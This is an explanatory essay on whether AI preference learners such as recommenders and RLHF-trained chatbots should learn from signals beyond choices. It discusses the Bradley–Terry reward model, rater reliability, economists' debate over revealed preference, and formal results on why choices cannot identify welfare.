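# Whether AI systems that learn human preferences should use signals other than choices

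## What preference learners observe and what counts as a non-choice signal

A preference learner is a system that infers from human data what people want and then acts on the inference. Examples include the recommender that picks the next clip in a video app and a chatbot trained on people's judgments of its answers. Much of the data is choice data, which records what people did when the options had real consequences for them, such as which clip they played, which product they bought or when they closed the app. A non-choice signal is any other evidence of how someone values an option, such as a rating, a survey answer, a frown, a quickened pulse or electrical activity in the brain. Economists, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether preference learners should use such signals, and for what.

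A person might watch short videos for two hours every night and say every morning that the time was badly spent. The app's logs record the two hours, a few hundred swipes and a return visit each evening, but they include the morning complaint only if somebody asks for it. Someone looking only at the logs would conclude that the person is satisfied. But the complaint doesn't prove that the watching was a lapse. It may be a considered judgement, or the person may be tired or repeating what people generally say about screens, and by evening they may sincerely want the videos again.

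In AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at Google, says YouTube began to survey its users because people can look back on time spent watching and wish they had gone to bed or read a book. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders, argues that developers cannot infer from behaviour alone which of their own desires people would endorse.

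### From responses to scores

The developer of a preference learner shows people some options and records how they respond. The developer then fits a reward model to these responses. This model gives each outcome a score that estimates how good people find it. Finally, the developer trains a second system to produce outputs that score well. For chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop in which the half-trained system produces new outputs, people judge some of them, and the reward model improves alongside the system. The reward model is needed because training requires a score for every attempt, far more than people could supply by hand.

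The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, sets out the usual arrangement. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and a penalty during training keeps the chatbot from straying too far from the version it started as. To get from marks to numbers, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

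P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so people should pick A about 73 times in 100. With a difference of 3, that rises to about 95, and equal scores give an even split. The formula follows from giving each option a positive strength, equal to e raised to the power of its score, and making A's chance of being picked its share of the two strengths combined.

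Fitting works in the opposite direction, from picks to scores. The developer adjusts the scores to make the picks that people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. With the scores above, picking A gives a loss of 0.31 and picking B gives a loss of 1.31, and the less probable pick changes the scores more.

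The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same votes as 2 and 1, so the fitted numbers show which option people favour but not whether either is any good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the book behind the course, that the winning answer is often just the better of those on offer. If a developer ranked clips by fitting scores to the viewer's picks, the ranking would not show whether the best clip is better than going to bed, unless going to bed was one of the options. The formula also treats every kind of response the same way, whether it is a purchase, a vote in a survey or a label that software has inferred from a recording of somebody's face.

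Recommenders usually compute their scores differently. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. According to the paper, the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, meaning measured use of the product, such as the probability that a user will click on, like or comment on an item. Platforms often add hundreds of further adjustments. Someone has to set the weights, and how they do so matters. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but over the longer run more people kept coming back.

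### The signals, sorted

The kinds of human data differ in what a developer gets, how often, at what price, and in how much say the person has.

| Signal | What the developer records | How often | Cost | Can the person withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential choices | Clicks, purchases, minutes watched, return visits | Continuously, for every user | Next to nothing per record | Only by leaving, or by switching off or hiding the history |
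| Hypothetical choices | The option someone says they would take | Whenever a researcher asks | The respondent's time | Yes, by declining or answering falsely |
| Ratings and comparisons | A score for one item, or an order among several | For a small sample of users, or all day long from paid raters | Low for a pop-up survey, high for professional raters | Yes |
| Satisfaction and mood reports | An answer about a session, a week or life in general | Seldom more than once a session | Cheap to ask, but small effects need very large samples | Yes |
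| Bodily reactions | Facial movement, gaze, pulse, sweating | Many times a second while a sensor runs | A camera or wearable, plus the work of interpreting it | The person can refuse the sensor but only partly control the reaction |
| Brain activity | Voltages at the scalp, or other measures of neural activity | Many times a second while the person wears the equipment | Special equipment, and often calibration for each person | The person can refuse the equipment but hardly control the response |

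Choices are the most plentiful signal. YouTube says its recommender learns from over 80 billion signals a day, with watch history among the main ones. Users who object can pause or clear that history, or browse in Incognito mode, according to YouTube's guide to its recommendations. But Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences describes signals of this kind as cheap to collect but noisy, and pairwise comparisons as reliable but expensive.

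The line between choices and non-choice signals is blurry. A like takes almost no effort and is visible to other people, so it resembles a public rating more than a purchase. Pressing a "see less like this" button is an unusually direct choice about what to see in the future, because it changes the feed, even though the button looks like a survey question. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few percent of users use such controls at all.

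Hypothetical choices come from questions such as "would you buy this at 75 cents?" In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) had some participants make real decisions about buying snacks at 25 and 75 cents, while others evaluated the same snacks and prices without buying anything. They cite earlier research which found that people tend to overstate what they would pay, especially for things that seem virtuous. The early night that the viewer would "of course" choose if asked also seems virtuous.

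*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number that a person gives one item, and a comparison as an ordering of two. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people generally find comparisons easier, though each one carries little information. Ratings can be inconsistent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated machines and often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with nearly the same measured return. On platforms, the bigger problem is that users tend to rate generously. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with four of its five options favourable. Few users see such surveys, but the platform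 can sample them at random, whereas a small and unrepresentative minority often produces most of the clicks.

A satisfaction or mood report covers a stretch of time. Meta ran a survey programme that asked people what they had experienced on Facebook and Instagram over the past seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. The viewer's morning verdict is also a report of this type. It is a negative judgement of two hours of viewing, but it doesn't show which of a few hundred clips were to blame. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same trade-off in machine learning generally, where judging a whole episode gives the person more context but makes it harder to assign credit or fault.

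Bodily reactions and brain activity can be recorded without asking the person any questions. A sensor supplies a stream of measurements, and a classifier called a decoder turns them into a label or a probability. To train a decoder, the developer needs cases in which the person's aim is already known. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Cui and colleagues used incentives to give people a known objective, recorded their facial reactions and gestures as they watched a machine act, and learned how those reactions related to reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), brain recordings from twelve people helped a system learn faster. The recordings captured the error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices an error.

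### The paid rater makes no consequential choice

Standard training from human feedback, which developers describe as learning from preferences, already uses non-choice data. For example, a rater at a data company reads two chatbot answers to a stranger's prompt and marks one as better, but does not have to use that answer, follow its advice or pay for it. Any consequence for the rater comes through quality checks, which often measure agreement with other raters. The mark is therefore a stated evaluation, a judgement of an option that a person gives in words, on a scale or as a hypothetical choice.

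A rater's ranking need not reflect what the rater would personally like, because the client supplies instructions. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. He leaves open whether raters follow such instructions or their own values. Even so, a smaller contract for this data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to throw away much of the early material.

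Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat raters' judgements as survey answers, with the failings that survey researchers have documented for sixty years: people answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgements, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that judgements are probably sound where one answer is clearly better, so the finding matters most for questions of value. It is hard to tell good judgements from bad using the datasets alone. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a typical dataset contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's judgement, often with a time stamp, but seldom records how long the rater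 had been working or what they had just read. They suspect that tired or distressed raters push the scores in a consistent direction, and they have a plan to test this but have not yet done so.

Some feedback on AI systems comes closer to a real choice. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and the company trains on which one the user selects. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side. These users want the better option for their own purposes, even if the stakes are low.

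Recommenders also combine choices with other signals. YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys alongside viewing behaviour, likes and subscriptions, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items. In practice, then, the large developers have decided to use both, without much argument. They have not settled which signals to include or what to use each one for.

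### Predictor, target, check

A developer can use a signal as a predictor, a target or a check. A predictor helps forecast what people would choose. A target is what training maximises. The developer keeps a check out of training and uses it to audit a system that learned from something else.

These three uses of the morning verdict give the viewer very different products. Suppose the app collects verdicts from many people and finds that those who complain are more likely to accept a nightly time limit when it offers one. The verdict is then a predictor of choices, and the developer would have no reason to collect it if it didn't help predict any. If the verdict is the target, the recommender picks clips to raise the morning rating, and might stop offering them at eleven, even on nights when the viewer would have kept watching. If the verdict is a check, the recommender still learns from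 watch time, while the company asks a sample of people for their verdicts each morning and investigates when watch time rises and the verdicts get worse.

The main positions in the debate differ over which of these roles, if any, non-choice signals should have. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economist's model. Bernheim and colleagues admit survey answers as predictors. In their experiments, hypothetical answers taken at face value predicted real behaviour badly, but the errors were regular enough for a model trained on some real choices to correct them. Others would make reported wellbeing, or an involuntary reaction, the target itself, which is a far more demanding use of the signal. If people call documentaries time well spent whether or not they got anything out of them, a forecasting model can learn to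 discount those ratings, but a system that maximises the ratings will recommend documentaries even to people who get nothing out of them.

The term "predictor" can mislead, because platforms also predict in the opposite direction, using clicks to estimate survey answers. Few users answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and uses the predictions in ranking. Such predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with real answers at about 0.2.

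Whether a number is a target or a check can also be unclear, depending on where a company uses it. Cunningham and colleagues separate the terms inside a ranking formula from the metrics used to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a change goes live. A survey score inside the formula is a target. If a score is used only to decide which changes go live, a company that spends years keeping whatever raises it and dropping the rest is still optimising for it, slowly and by hand. Broad satisfaction surveys are a weak check anyway. Two platforms used them to judge new features, but the workshop agreed that most ranking changes move them too little to detect, and an internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions. The viewer's mornings could therefore get slightly worse with every release without any single test detecting it.

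## The case for learning from choices alone

Economists have long judged how people fare by what they choose. In the early 2000s, some proposed adding brain scans and measures of happiness, under the name of neuroeconomics. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended the older practice in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which came out in 2008 in a volume that also contained several replies. Much of the essay is about how economists should build and test models, but it also makes a claim about welfare that a developer who wants to learn from choices alone would need.

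Welfare ordinarily means how well a person's life goes for them. Gul and Pesendorfer define it more narrowly, so that option x is better for someone than option y if and only if that person would choose x over y, given the opportunity. They call welfare "synonymous with choice behavior" in a passage that Schipper (2009) reproduces in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*. Under this definition, no brain scan or questionnaire could show that someone had chosen badly for themselves. In the slides for his talk *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer calls this notion of welfare "a definition, not a theory". Critics can replace a definition but can't disprove it, and Pesendorfer adds in the slides that neuroeconomists have no replacement to offer.

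Gul and Pesendorfer allow non-choice evidence to suggest a theory but give that evidence no further role. Suppose a psychologist concludes from a survey that people watch videos at night out of habit and would like to stop. If this theory predicts some new behaviour, such as accepting a time limit, an economist can test the prediction against behaviour and ignore the survey. If it predicts no new behaviour, Gul and Pesendorfer call it vacuous.

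The phrase "given the opportunity" makes this position less naive than it looks. Someone who watches short videos for two hours has chosen each clip over the next one and over closing the app, but may never have had the chance to decide at seven in the evening whether the app should lock at ten. Gul and Pesendorfer take such advance choices seriously. In earlier work on temptation, which Schipper also excerpts, they describe a person who picks a vegetarian restaurant in the morning because they expect to crave a hamburger at lunch.

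The simplest model of choice has no room for such a person. It values a menu A by its best item:

U(A) = the largest u(x) among the options x in A

where u(x) is the value of a single option. On this formula, taking the hamburger off the menu can never help, because a diner who doesn't want it can ignore it. Someone who prefers the shorter menu has therefore shown, by a choice, that having the hamburger available is itself a cost. A developer who trusts only choices could treat the viewer's morning complaint the same way, by offering a lock and seeing whether the viewer takes it.

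Gul and Pesendorfer also object to the welfare analysis they think neuroeconomists want to do with their measurements. In a passage quoted in *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they call it "social activism" because it amounts to "a recommendation for someone to change his preferences" or for an authority to step in. Standard welfare economics takes preferences as given and asks how well institutions serve them. An economist can tell a government that a tax leaves people with less of what they would choose, but telling people that they want the wrong things is closer to a therapist's job.

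### From markets to recommenders

The argument applies best to preference learners when the chooser bears the consequences. Someone who buys a bad kettle is stuck using it, while a paid rater who prefers the worse of two chatbot answers loses very little. The buyer also knows things no rater could, such as how small the kitchen is, and these affect the purchase without anyone having to ask about them. The argument weakens as the stakes shrink. A swipe takes a second or two, so people have little reason to get it right, and a developer can learn much more from a cancelled subscription.

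Choices are also plentiful. A viewer who likes Bulgarian choral music will reveal it within an evening, but a survey that reaches a few users a year would probably miss it. Users also keep making choices after the developer changes the system, so some errors show up quickly. But more data doesn't correct an error that all the clicks share. If people tend to click on whatever is loudest, collecting more clicks only gives the developer a more precise measure of that tendency.

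A developer who relies on choices can also avoid adopting a theory of the good life. A developer who trains on reported wellbeing has to decide whether to ask people about their mood during a clip, their satisfaction after a session or their life as a whole, and each question would favour a different product. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Hausman (2010) examined proposals to direct economic policy towards happiness, including Daniel Kahneman's idea of adding up momentary pleasures. He concluded that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction, because the notion of happiness is very ambiguous and there are serious objections to equating it with welfare. His conclusion only partly supports learning from choices alone, because a person who chooses on false information can end up with something they don't prefer.

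Relying on choices also doesn't remove the need for judgement. YouTube's clicks and watch time were both records of behaviour, and the company still had to decide which to maximise. Smith makes a similar point about economics in general on Noahpinion, arguing that even with perfect choice data, somebody has to decide whether to add up everyone's utility equally or to look at the person who has least, and no data can settle that. One of his readers objected that Gul and Pesendorfer were writing about each individual's welfare, not about how to weigh different people's welfare together. The objection is fair, but a recommender's designers face the same problem with one person's conflicting choices, such as swiping three hundred times on Tuesday night and deleting the app on Wednesday.

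### Who may overrule the chooser

The best argument for learning from choices alone is that it limits a company's power over its users. If a system discounts what users choose, someone at the company has decided when it should, and that person has never met the users and works for a firm with a stake in the decision. A firm that can use other signals can choose the one that makes its product look good, and users can't easily find out or object.

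The firm may also be wrong. The economists Manski and Sheshinski warn other economists against overoptimistic claims for paternalistic policies. They argue that a credible analysis should treat the planner as boundedly rational too, meaning limited in knowledge and reasoning like everyone else. They are writing about governments, but engineers are no less limited. A company that misjudges what makes a good evening can impose its mistake on all its users at once, including the night nurse for whom two hours of silly videos really are the best part of the day, whereas a viewer who misjudges an evening loses only that evening.

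A familiar objection is that every recommender influences its users, because someone has to decide what appears first and whether the next clip starts by itself. An anti-paternalist can accept this and still distinguish between arranging options and overriding a decision. The harder problem for the choice-only view is that people also make decisions in words. If a viewer tells the app to show nothing after eleven, and the app ignores this because the viewer kept swiping last night, it has overruled the viewer as surely as if it had blocked the videos unasked.

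The anti-paternalist argument favours whatever people put forward as their decision, whether by buying, cancelling or saying what they want the system to do, so it doesn't favour clicks over everything else. It counts most heavily against a system that infers someone's "real" wishes from a racing pulse or a brain recording and uses that inference to override what the person has said and done.

### What economics studies and what is good for someone

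Gul and Pesendorfer's definition is mainly a claim about what economists study. Economists may limit their subject to choices and the institutions that respond to them. The claim that whatever a person would choose is good for that person is different and much more contentious. Designing a system that acts on someone's behalf requires some view on whether that claim is true, and a definition can't supply one. If a company says its recommender raises users' welfare, and means by this that users get what they would choose, it hasn't answered a user who asks whether all this watching is good for them.

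Camerer, an economist who works with brain data, makes a related complaint in *The case for mindful economics*. He argues that Gul and Pesendorfer exclude non-choice data through how they define economics, and that nobody can debate a definition. They could answer that a definition everyone can apply is better than an unresolvable dispute about happiness. Smith gives them some support by observing in 2015 that no standard of welfare based on psychology had gained much ground against the choice-based one, though he finds their logic unconvincing and thinks a choice-based standard is as much a matter of opinion as any other.

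That is a sensible reason to make choices the default, but neither it nor the other reasons for trusting choices show that other evidence should be ignored. The purchase is good evidence of what would serve the buyer because the buyer has a stake in the kettle and knows the kitchen. Other evidence can still outweigh a choice, and a choice is weaker evidence when the person making it lacks that stake or knowledge.

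Anti-paternalism is a different argument because it protects a decision even when the decision is a poor one. It limits what a system may do without limiting what the system's developer may find out. A waiter who notices that a regular customer always feels ill after the oysters can mention it and still bring them. Similarly, a company could survey its users to check on a recommender without letting the answers override anyone's choices.

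### Whether choices are all there is to a preference

Schipper, also an economist, argues that even standard economics relies on facts that choices can't reveal. He imagines a black box that picks x when it could have had y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever is inside is better off with x. Schipper thinks most economists would feel tricked if they then learned that the box contained a machine, because they don't attribute welfare to machines. They would have changed their minds because of a fact other than the box's choices.

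No finite series of choices can distinguish a person from every possible machine. In Schipper's example, Bob wants to make sure that Ann is human before he marries her, and he accepts only choices as evidence. He offers her an option that pays $100 if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers. If she doesn't take it, she gets a default that pays nothing. An educated person sees immediately that the option is a sure win. A machine that searches through the odd numbers for a counterexample never finishes, so it never takes the option. But a machine that says yes to everything would pass the test. Bob could catch that machine by reversing the bet, but another machine would pass both versions. In general, an engineer can copy any finite set of a person's choices into a table and build a machine that reads its answers from the table.

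Schipper also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of the axioms economists use to describe consistent choosers. One such axiom is that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. To prove this result, he takes an arbitrary computer program and builds a machine that first runs the program, then makes choices that fit the axioms only if the program finishes. A procedure that could determine whether the machine fits the axioms could therefore determine whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

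The theorem is a weaker objection to the choice-only view than the table is. It rules out every general procedure, including one that reads the machine's code, so it doesn't favor non-choice evidence. And if a machine always answers, anyone can test it on a small set of options by trying every menu (three options give only seven).

Gul and Pesendorfer also have an answer to the black box objection. They write that economists never aimed to fill their models with "flesh-and-blood human beings", and they could add that economists decide whom to study before they start. That works for an experimenter with a room full of volunteers, but less well for a platform whose logs mix people with automated accounts, because the developer needs something besides the clicks to decide whose clicks matter. Still, this is a small concession, since knowing that a viewer is human doesn't show that the viewer's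 survey answers should correct their clicks.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the view's account of what preferences are. They class Gul and Pesendorfer as behaviourists, who treat preferences and beliefs as shorthand for patterns of behaviour. Dietrich and List hold that preferences are real mental states, which scientists can't observe directly but can learn about, as physicists learn about electrons from their traces. They see no principled reason to restrict the evidence to choices, because the range of things scientists can observe keeps growing. They also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists use pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived. On this view, a log of clips is evidence of a viewer's preferences but is distinct from them.

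Dietrich and List leave questions of welfare aside, so their argument bears on how the viewer fares only if we add the premise that a person's welfare depends partly on states of mind that choices reveal imperfectly. Two viewers with identical logs could then be faring differently if one is contented and the other miserable. One reply, based on Gul and Pesendorfer's test, is that misery worth caring about will sooner or later affect some choice, such as whether to accept a time limit. This reply is good for forecasting but weak for welfare, because people can be miserable and have nothing better to choose. Someone who watches all evening because there is nobody to talk to may go on choosing the videos every time.

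A brain recording still doesn't directly show what somebody wants. Dietrich and List distinguish sharply between the mind and the brain, and they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't reduce decisions to brain processes.

### Mistakes

American tourists in London often look left before crossing the road, as they would at home, and some of them step in front of a car coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer fit this into the standard model by saying that the strategy of crossing only when the road is clear isn't available to these tourists. Camerer finds the description strained, since nothing prevents a tourist from looking right. He compares the error to one that people make in the Stroop test, where they have to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and often read out the word instead. Practice makes such errors rarer, and fatigue and distraction make them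 more common. A model in which the right answer is unavailable doesn't explain either fact.

Letting the next clip start by itself may be more like looking left out of habit than like choosing a restaurant, in which case much of a two-hour viewing record reflects habit. But someone who studies only choices can still recognise the tourist's mistake without a brain scanner, because the same person crosses carefully at home and would pay a lot not to be run over. Camerer nearly agrees. He prefers to identify mistakes from people's own choices where possible, and he says that economists who separate choices from preferences must now explain when the two differ and what governments should do about it. He admits he has little to say about what this means for welfare. Anyone who wants to train on reported regret must give the same explanation, since people can also be wrong in their regrets.

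Camerer cites a result that contradicts one claim in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay. They wrote that the advocates of neuroeconomics had no example of inferring a feature of someone's choices from brain imaging. The result comes from a study Camerer co-wrote on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. The researchers estimated each person's aversion from choices about money and found that it rose and fell with activity in part of the brain's frontal lobe. By extrapolating to people with no activity there, they predicted a value of 0.85 for patients with damage to that region. The patients' choices later gave 0.82. The scans led to an accurate prediction, but the researchers needed choices to interpret the scans and to confirm the prediction, and the scans didn't show whether any of the choices was good for the person who made it.

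### Bernheim's middle position

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, places himself between the two camps. Bernheim, who later led the snack experiment with hypothetical choices, shares many of Gul and Pesendorfer's concerns and explains them with a simple model. Let x stand for the conditions an economist can observe, such as prices and income, and ω for everything unobserved. Together they produce brain activity z = Z(x, ω), and the brain activity and the conditions produce a choice y = Y(z, x, ω). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

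y = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω) = f(x, ω)

An economist with enough records of people's choices and the conditions they faced can estimate how choices vary with conditions without knowing anything about what happens in the brain. If two theories of the brain imply the same relation between conditions and choices, the difference between them doesn't matter for that purpose. If they imply different relations, the economist can in principle use records of choices to tell them apart. Bernheim asks rhetorically whether good economics also requires mastery of string theory. The argument is even stronger for a large recommender system, because its developer has billions of records and knows the hour, the clip and the last fifty clips.

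But Bernheim also thinks that even the most sceptical economist must admit that the right data are sometimes missing and seldom come from ideal conditions. New kinds of data might then help, if their advocates name a specific question and show how the data would help answer it. A developer lacks the right data when considering a nightly time limit that no user has ever had. To learn from choices alone, the developer could offer the limit to a few thousand people and see who accepts, which is far easier for a platform than trying out a tax is for a government.

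Such experiments help a developer predict what people will do, but they are less useful for judging welfare when a person's choices conflict. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) discusses several proposals for such cases. Most equate welfare with wellbeing, and some look for objectives behind the choices that would explain the inconsistency. Someone who relies strictly on choices could instead rank two options only where the person's choices agree. If a viewer accepts the lock at noon and switches it off at midnight, that rule ranks neither the videos nor sleep above the other. It imposes no theory of the good life on the viewer, but the developer still has to decide what the app should do at midnight.

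## What choices cannot reveal

When data leave a question open, developers usually collect more. That helps if the data are noisy or the sample is small, but not if the problem is identification, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could single out one answer among rival explanations. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out either number by hearing the sum again.

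In the Bradley–Terry formula, votes determine the differences between scores but not their absolute values. Choice data in general have a similar gap, which affects how developers decide, as they regularly must, which of two sets of options to offer people.

### Which menu leaves someone better off

Even unlimited data about a perfectly rational person can't show which situations make that person better off, according to Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. The difficulty arises because people may care about what they could have picked as well as what they did pick. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call it the Non-Comparability Problem. Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from taking option x out of menu X. The person takes whichever x makes U(X, x) largest. Now add any quantity W that depends on the menu alone:

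Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

W(X) is the same for every option in a menu, so it never changes which option ranks highest. U and Ũ therefore predict the same choice from every menu. But W can take any value for each menu, so Ũ can rank the menus in any order.

Bernheim and colleagues illustrate this with Norma, a character from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. But she is also selfish, and badly wants someone else to make the decision and give her all the money.

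Suppose Norma values having all the money at 10 and an equal split at 6, but guilt subtracts 5 if she chooses selfishly. A second woman values having all the money at 5 and an equal split at 6, perhaps because she likes her friend, and feels no guilt either way.

| | Norma | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the split | 6 | 6 |
| She chooses to take everything | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Someone else hands her everything | 10 | 5 |

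Both women choose the split, and their utilities match for everything they could choose. If someone else hands them all the money, Norma's utility rises from 6 to 10, while the second woman's falls from 6 to 5. The only difference between them is a W of 5 on the menu that contains just "everything", which doesn't affect either woman's choices. We can tell them apart by asking each how guilty she would feel about taking the money.

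A recommender's designers are in the same position as the person who might step in. They change the menu users choose from when they decide whether the next clip starts by itself or whether celebrity gossip appears in the feed. An experiment can show what users pick under each version, but the designers need some view about W to conclude that one version is better for users.

Letting people choose between menus, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does by picking a vegetarian restaurant in the morning, would not distinguish Norma from the second woman. If Norma could hand the decision to somebody who would certainly give her everything, she would still be the one who deprived her friend. She would therefore still feel the guilt, compare 5 with 6, and keep the decision. The second woman would make the same comparison and also keep it.

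Adding further layers of choice doesn't help either. Bernheim and colleagues consider someone who picks a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and write the person's utility as

V = u(x) + π₁(x, M₁) + π₂(M₁, M₂) + … + π_J(M_{J−1}, M_J)

Here u(x) is the value of the dish itself, M₁ is the restaurant's menu, M₂ is the set of restaurants, and so on up to level J. Each π is the pleasure or discomfort of choosing at that level, and it is zero when there is only one option. Proposition 1 states that choices at all J levels place no restriction on u, which is what somebody needs to know before giving another person a dish. For any other function put in place of u, some other set of feelings about choosing will fit the same choices exactly. The proof offsets each change in an item's u with an opposite change in the feeling about choosing that item. It then carries the correction up from level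 to level until the only term left is for the topmost menu, which the person never chose.

### What the person wants and how well they pursue it

Norma at least acts rationally on her feelings. A developer who allows for mistakes must infer both what people want and how well they pursue it from the same record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the record isn't enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless.

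The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching adds nothing. Even then, several strange accounts of the viewer who watches two hours of videos a night remain possible: the viewer may want to make exactly those swipes and succeed perfectly, may want nothing and swipe anyway, or may hate every swipe and always do the worst thing available. Nobody would believe the last account, but it is consistent with the logs.

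Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. They find that the strange accounts are simple by this measure, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Every sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length, with both the reward and the planner reversed. If the sensible account describes a viewer who wants to sleep and often fails, its counterpart describes a viewer who wants to stay awake, aims for the opposite, and often fails at that. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could encode any explanation in a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the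 strange ones, on the grounds that a full description of human biases would need so much detail.

People do judge what others want, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and we cannot learn them from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe.

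Choices can reveal a lot about a person, including her mistakes, if we assume something about what she cares about. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman who bets on a coin. Before any flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she switches to the second bet, although it pays less in total. If she cares about money and not about coins, she must believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. An economist can infer this from her bets, without a survey. But the same bets would fit a rational woman who enjoys betting on tails after three heads. That taste is easy to dismiss, but it is much harder to rule out things a person might want from an evening of watching videos.

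### Longer sessions and lower utility

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. The platform in their model aims to make users happy, but it observes only what they do and takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

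The user watches a stream of items. While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to it on average, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The time would have been worth W per item elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and then the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Once the reflective self has had enough, it has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. This gives

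expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when it would rather leave. The user foresees this and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

In this example, v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform steadily increases p. Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high p "moreish".

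| p | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

The platform sees sessions grow from 5 items to nearly 15, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, as here, the value of p that makes sessions longest leaves the user with zero utility. The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because content with p = 0 and q = 8/9 also produces sessions averaging nine items, but with a utility of 18 instead of 6.

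In the model, long sessions aren't necessarily bad for users. If moreish items are also more valuable, utility and session length can rise together for a while. Where the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility. But a platform can't tell from session lengths whether it meets those conditions.

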